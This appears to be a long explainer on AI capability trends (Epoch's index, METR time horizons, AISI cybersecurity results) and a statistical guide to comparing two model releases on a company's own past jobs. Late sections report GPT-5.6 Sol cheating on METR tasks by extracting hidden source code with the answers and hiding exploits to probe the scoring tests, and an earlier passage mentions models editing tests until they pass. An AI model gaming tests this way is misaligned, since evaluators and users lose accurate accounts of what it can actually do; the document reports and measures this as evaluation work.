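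Astra is about 12 points above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's index. If those 12 points alone raised the score from 0.5% to 62.7%, each point multiplied the odds of success by about 1.6, which is possible for a test that separates models sharply. But at that rate, Claude Opus 5 would have scored about 11%, and it scored 30%. General ability therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. Labs may have trained their models on similar environments once the test was public, or some models may be particularly good at them.

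In a comment that OpenAI published with the release, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a real leap for frontier models because Astra had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments and more efficient at learning how to do so. His view is compatible with a steady rise on the index.

### METR's series and its doubling times

An advantage of METR's time horizons is that people understand the unit. The first four values below come from METR's January 2026 table for its enlarged task set, and the last two come from later measurements.

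| Model | Release or announcement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h |

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the year the trend starts from. In its January analysis, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

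Whether a release counts as a jump can depend on the trend it is compared with. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 134 days after it released Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it should have grown from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 8 hours 30 minutes in that time, and Mythos Preview's horizon of "at least 16 hours" was far above that. If it doubles every 89 days, it should have reached about 15 hours, and the Mythos Preview figure is too imprecise to show whether the model was well ahead.

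The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results while treating the human times as uncertain estimates. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were consistently off by as much as individual people differ from each other. Counting people's failed attempts also raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time or how many months ahead of the trend a release is. The trend could change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

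### Why equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal gains

A chart with a logarithmic scale shows every doubling as the same distance, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as large an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 models and comparing that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

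Difficulty for the models rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, over most of the range. But it barely changed for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues observed that people spend much of a short task on the instructions, which may be one reason.

A model can therefore cross this stretch with very little improvement. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 4 minutes and its successor has one of 15 minutes. The horizon on METR's chart has nearly quadrupled, but if 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, the successor will succeed only slightly more often than the older model at either length. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking for this by comparing the two models' success rates at fixed task lengths as well as their horizons.

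They tested their curve against METR's straight line by leaving out whole families of related tasks, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing ones. Two versions of their approach gave better estimates than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the finding doesn't cast doubt on the growth measured over the past two years.

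Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how models have improved, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in the chart.

The problem could return as time horizons pass a day, because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond that. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement will look like a leap in the time horizon, and if it rises more steeply, a large improvement will look small.

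### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

The strongest evidence for a break comes from AISI's series of shorter cybersecurity tasks. AISI measures an 80% time horizon with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

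AISI couldn't determine how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend, because its test had too few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and also on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

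The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about language models, disputed the more dramatic accounts, arguing that Mythos Preview was near trend on Epoch's index. Epoch's September table doesn't include Mythos Preview, but it does include GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, about 1.5 points below the frontier trend for its date, even though it had exceeded both of AISI's cybersecurity trends. A model can therefore be well ahead of the trend in cybersecurity and still have an ordinary general score, so Marcus and AISI could both be right.

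METR's software tasks are closer to cybersecurity than Epoch's index is, and they show a smaller break from the trend. When AISI recalculated METR's trend since late 2024 for the 80% horizon, adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's advance was a one-off. Either both companies had made a similar jump at about the same time, or the trend in cybersecurity had become steeper.

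Evidence from inside Anthropic favours a steeper trend, at least for that company. METR worked there from August to October 2026 with access to results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's score on its own index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in thezvi, argues that the case for a single step at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, fails once the unreleased models are included, though it could be made from public models alone.

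Epoch's public scores also suggest that Anthropic sped up. Its models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are rough because each is based on only two models. Part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier, which continued to rise at 14 points a year. Sonnet 4.5 was about five points below the frontier trend, and Fable 5 was slightly above it.

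METR's estimate has serious limits. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate the real gain. METR also acknowledged that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period it used for comparison.

### Slower growth on real research tasks

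All of these trends come from tests that researchers designed to be scored. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that progress on real work is much slower. In September 2026 he read OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks as showing roughly flat horizons. Using data up to October, he concluded in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks had grown since June, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* forecast predicted. He thinks tests favour clear-cut tasks, whereas real work is messier. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail.

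METR's own latest results partly support him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update with evidence on public models, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

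Naam's comparison can understate improvement because OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to hand over, and they are likely to choose harder ones as models improve. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks. Suppose an older model completes 80% of two-hour jobs with clear instructions, and its successor completes 80% of two-hour jobs with vague instructions. The measured horizon stays at two hours although the model has improved. The messiness of real work would produce a similar result. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would have to give an old model and a new one the same real jobs.

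## How to compare two releases across task lengths

A company that keeps records of its own work can run a small version of the comparison missing from OpenAI's figures. It can give both models the same jobs that people have already finished, under the same conditions, and see how the gap between the models changes with the length of the job.

### Choosing the jobs

With past jobs, somebody already knows roughly how long each one took and what an acceptable result looks like. The company with the billing software could choose at random from the repairs its engineers closed in the past six months. If it asked engineers for memorable examples, it would get too many jobs that were unusually hard or went badly wrong. The sample should also include repairs that people gave up on, or it will be easier than the real work.

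Each job has to start from the state it was in before the person began. For a code repair, that means an old copy of the code with its later history deleted, because that history contains the fix. Private or recent jobs are safer than old public ones, which may have been in a model's training data.

The company can then sort the jobs into bands by how long they take a person, such as up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, four to 16 hours, and longer. The times should come from people who know the work about as well as those who would otherwise do it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same repairs, enough to move a job up one or two of these bands.

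For another source of jobs, Willison recommends saving tasks that current models fail and trying them again on later releases, a tip he picked up from Ethan Mollick. This is an easy way to notice that something has become possible, but the comparison favors the newer model if only that model is run on the saved jobs. Suppose a model always succeeds on a third of jobs, never on another third, and half the time on the rest. If a user saves every job it fails on the first try, the same model will complete about one in six of them on a second try. The older model therefore has to be run on the saved jobs again too.

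### Keeping the conditions equal

To test whether the model itself has improved, the user should give both releases the same harness, instructions, tools, effort setting and budget. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness could matter more than changing the model. A "high" effort setting may also mean different things in the two releases, so it helps to set a limit in dollars or hours as well.

If a team has spent months adjusting its scaffold to the older model, the newer model may perform worse in that scaffold than it could in another. Someone deciding which model to buy can run a second comparison, with each model in the scaffold the team would use for it. This second comparison tests the model and scaffold together, so its results belong in a separate table.

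Repeating each job shows how consistent a model is, but repeats are a poor substitute for more jobs. With the mixture described above of jobs that always, never and sometimes succeed, running 20 jobs four times each gives about as much information about the overall success rate as running 27 different jobs once. Treating the 80 runs as 80 separate jobs would make the calculated margin of error about 1.7 times too small. Two runs of each job are usually a sensible compromise. It helps to start them on different days and alternate between the models, so that one server fault doesn't spoil both runs or affect only one model.

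### Grading without knowing the model

The grader should write down what counts as acceptable before the runs begin, then receive the results in random order without the models' names. For software, automatic tests can reject the clear failures, and a person can judge the rest. The grader should also check whether a model broke the rules, for example by editing the tests until they passed.

For each run, the user records whether the result was acceptable, how often a person had to step in, how long the run took and what it cost. Elapsed time is easy to forget, but a repair that arrives in 20 minutes may be worth more than the same repair the next morning.

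### Counting the help a model needs

A model sometimes completes a job only because a person kept it on course. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an automatic classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. The success rate generally rose between January and July across several bands of estimated human time. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention. If the success rate in that band had been 60%, for example, the agents would have completed fewer than 30% of the tasks without help.

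A count of successes alone can hide a large improvement. Suppose two models each complete 24 of 30 long jobs, a success rate of 80%, but the older one needs help on 18 of the 24 and the newer one on only 6. Without help, the older model completes 20% of the jobs and the newer one 60%, so only the newer one is much use overnight, when nobody is there to help.

An intervention is anything a person does after the run starts that the model needed in order to continue or to be right, such as correcting it, answering a question or restarting a stalled run. Repairs to the final result count too, because work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes. Routine clicks to grant permission take attention but reveal little about ability, so they should be counted separately.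 Minutes of attention are more informative than the number of interventions, since one intervention may take ten seconds and another an hour.

People may also help one model sooner than the other, particularly if they know which is new. To avoid this, the user leaves each model alone until it stops or reaches its budget, then has the result graded. If the model failed, the user gives it one standard hint and has the second result graded too. Each model then has two success rates, one without help and one with at most one hint.

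In November OpenAI published a follow-up that reports how often agents completed tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 2.0 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 2.7 |

The gain in points was almost the same in both bands, but the ratio was larger for the longer tasks, as expected from compounding. This isn't a controlled comparison of releases. The models changed over those seven months, but the scaffolds and the researchers' requests probably did too. The human times were also estimates.

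The type of work made an even larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks for launching them, and 25% of tasks for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the long jobs in a company's sample are mostly of one type and the short ones mostly of another, a difference between bands may have little to do with length, so the company should also record each job's type.

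### How many jobs it takes

If the two models' true success rates are p and q, the number of jobs each model needs is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.85 assumes a test with the conventional 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a difference that exists. The table applies the formula to the models from the earlier example, which get 99% and 99.5% of steps right and never repair an error.

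| Steps in the job | Success rates | Jobs per model | Steps per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% and 99.5% | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 10 | 90.4% and 95.1% | 480 | 4,800 |
| 50 | 60.5% and 77.8% | 108 | 5,400 |
| 138 | 25.0% and 50.1% | 55 | 7,600 |
| 200 | 13.4% and 36.7% | 51 | 10,200 |
| 500 | 0.7% and 8.2% | 114 | 57,000 |

Distinguishing the two releases takes about 4,700 quick questions per model, but only 55 jobs of 138 steps. Jobs of any length between about 100 and 300 steps work about as well, requiring 50 to 65 per model. The last row is only a rough guide because the formula is inaccurate when one model almost never succeeds.

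The set of 55 long jobs takes less time to grade than the 4,700 quick questions, but it doesn't save computation. The jobs contain about 7,600 steps, 60% more than the number of questions. A failed job of 138 steps counts as one failure whether the model made one error or three, so the score loses some information about each step. If checking a quick answer takes a minute and checking a long job takes 15, grading takes 78 hours for the questions and 14 hours for the jobs. Long jobs also test whether a model repairs its errors, which quick questions barely test.

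Most real comparisons involve gaps smaller than 25 points. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from 85% takes about 118 jobs per model, and distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385. With 20 jobs per model, the gap must be as large as 50% versus 88% for a user to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a team tries a new model on a handful of jobs and sees no improvement, that is very weak evidence that the model is no better.

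### Giving both models the same jobs

These numbers apply when each model receives its own random set of jobs. If both models attempt the same jobs, neither can get an easier set by luck, and the user need only compare the jobs that one model completed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each of those jobs would be equally likely to favour either one. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

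Suppose the newer model completes eight jobs that the older one fails, and the older one completes one job that the newer one fails. Nine flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the result just meets the usual 5% standard. If the older model had completed two such jobs instead of one, the figure would be 11%, too high to meet the standard.

Pairing reduces the number of jobs needed more when both models tend to succeed on the same ones. If the older model succeeds on 25% of jobs and the newer one on 50%, and their results are independent, pairing doesn't reduce the number, and the usual formula for paired results requires about 60 jobs. If the newer model completes every job the older one does, about 30 are enough. Real cases probably fall in between, because a job that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another.

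A paired comparison needs fewer different jobs as well as fewer runs. It requires 30 to 60 past jobs, while two separate sets of 55 would require 110. A small company may only be able to make the paired comparison, since few have records of 110 repairs that each took an engineer three hours.

### Reading the results band by band

The table gives invented results for 30 jobs in each of five bands, with one attempt per model.

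| Human time | Older model | Newer model | Gap in points | Only newer succeeded | Only older succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 min | 29 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 min to 1 h | 23 | 26 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 h | 14 | 22 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 to 16 h | 6 | 12 | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Over 16 h | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The user should leave out the first and last bands when deciding which model is better, because both models nearly always succeed in the first and nearly always fail in the last. The first band is still useful for choosing which model to pay for. If both complete almost every short job, the cheaper or faster one is the sensible choice for those jobs.

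Among jobs of one to four hours, luck alone would produce a split as uneven as nine against one about 2% of the time. That is convincing if the user chose this band in advance, perhaps because most of the company's work falls into it, but less so if the user looked through three bands and picked the most striking. With three separate tests at the 5% level, there is about a 14% chance of finding at least one difference that doesn't exist. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 1.7%. The nine-against-one split narrowly fails to meet it.

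The three middle bands together contain 21 jobs that only the newer model completed and four that only the older one did. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand sets of 25 tosses. The user can therefore be confident that the newer model is better on jobs of this general length, but much less sure where the gain is largest, because the gaps of 27 points in one band and 20 in the next could easily have been reversed.

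A small team can test 30 jobs instead of 150, all from the band where it does most of its work. At the prices in the repair example, the attempts would cost $180 for both models together, and checking them would cost $1,200. If the newer model's success rate on repairs is 15 percentage points higher, it saves $20 per repair, and the comparison pays for itself after about 70 repairs. But a test of 30 jobs would often miss a gain of that size, so a team that does hundreds of repairs a year has good reason to test more.

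### What evaluators should publish

Organisations that test models for the public should publish the whole success curve, not only the point where it crosses 50%, because they can't know which job length matters to each reader. Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's estimated success rate at seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours of human time. A reader with one-hour jobs can see how much each release has changed the estimated success rate at that length.

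If an evaluator publishes only one horizon, the choice of horizon can determine which model looks better. On METR's older task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80%, Codex-Max led by 32 minutes to 27. METR's curves for the two models, reconstructed from these figures, cross at about 45 minutes, so Codex-Max would have been the better choice for shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 for longer ones. But the crossing could be due to chance, because the uncertainty was large. METR's range for the Codex-Max 50% horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes.

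Horizons reported without uncertainty ranges can be very misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

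Published intervals usually leave out some of the uncertainty too. When ErnestScribbler treated the human times as estimates instead of exact values, the intervals for METR's horizons became 14% wider. This is small compared with the systematic errors that could move all the horizons together.

The most useful figure for comparing two releases is the ratio of their horizons, with its own confidence interval. Both models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set tends to raise or lower both results. Separate intervals for the two horizons don't account for this, and they can overlap even when one model is clearly better. To get an interval for the ratio, an evaluator can resample the tasks thousands of times, calculate both horizons from each sample, and report the range of the resulting ratios.

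Evaluators should also publish how often each release succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task, the share of successes that needed human help, and the cost per completed job, including the cost of failed attempts and checking. Readers need to know the scaffold, effort setting and token limit that produced each result.

Results for individual runs are also worth publishing, with identifying details removed where necessary. METR releases its raw data and analysis code, which allowed Zhao, ErnestScribbler, and Nguyen and Fithian to discover things about the horizons that METR's chart didn't show.

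### Where METR's task set runs out

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set take people 16 hours or longer. If a model attempts each once and completes three, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Running the same five tasks again would narrow this range only a little, because a model's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result.

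METR also had to estimate the human times for most of its long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that 29% of the whole set, or about 66 tasks, has no valid timings. Paying several skilled people to spend days on each task is expensive, and some of those people will fail the task. Within weeks of the enlarged set's introduction, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated.

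GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another weakness. In June, METR (2026) tested the model and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same type of scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would score its work. The horizon depends enormously on how an evaluator treats such runs:

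| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. With a doubling every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

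Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheated has a drawback. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that cheated on tasks it could have completed honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the runs out can make the remaining tasks too easy, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

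METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A company comparing two releases may face the same problem on a smaller scale. It can score the results twice, counting cheating first as failure and then as success, and see whether the same release does better both times. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, which is another reason to give both releases identical instructions. For someone who wants to delegate work, cheating should normally count as failure, because a repair that passes the tests without fixing the fault still leaves the customer with a wrong invoice.

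Even a perfect set of this kind would leave out much ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, none involves other people or agents, few require the model to use a scarce resource carefully, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. The results predict fairly well which tasks of this kind a model can do, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that they are of almost no use for predicting whether models will replace human workers. But they are a weak basis for a company's decision about its own work.

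The tasks agents can complete reliably may be much shorter in real work than in METR's tests. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR measures task length by how long outsiders take, which could account for up to a factor of ten. That would leave a factor of three or four for other causes, such as unclear goals.

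### Tests of work that lasts days

Several 2026 tests go beyond METR's older set and measure different things. MirrorCode, which has models rebuild existing programs, tests whether they can keep a large piece of work consistent. Two releases might score the same on a quick coding test, yet after 10,000 lines one might write code that no longer fits its own design.

MirrorCode, however, gives the model a clear goal, which is to rebuild a specific program. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. Its examples were rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. The agents were significantly weaker at jobs that required strategic judgment or an understanding of how an opponent would respond. A release could therefore improve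 greatly on MirrorCode without becoming much better at planning a product.

In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, a model gets credit for each step it completes as well as for finishing. An evaluator can also record the step where most attempts stop, which may reveal a weakness that a series of short security exercises would miss.

METR's November update moves further from tasks that a program can score, since it includes the AI-designed evaluations that Newsroom America described. A model can answer every question about how evaluations work and still fail to identify which new one would be worth having, so a quick test would reveal little about its ability to design useful evaluations.

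This test can't yet separate one release from the next either, because METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Every model fails, which is the opposite of a ceiling effect. Graders could give partial credit, for example by ranking two models' designs without knowing which model produced each. That might reveal an improvement before any design was good enough to use, though it would take many designs and a lot of expert time.
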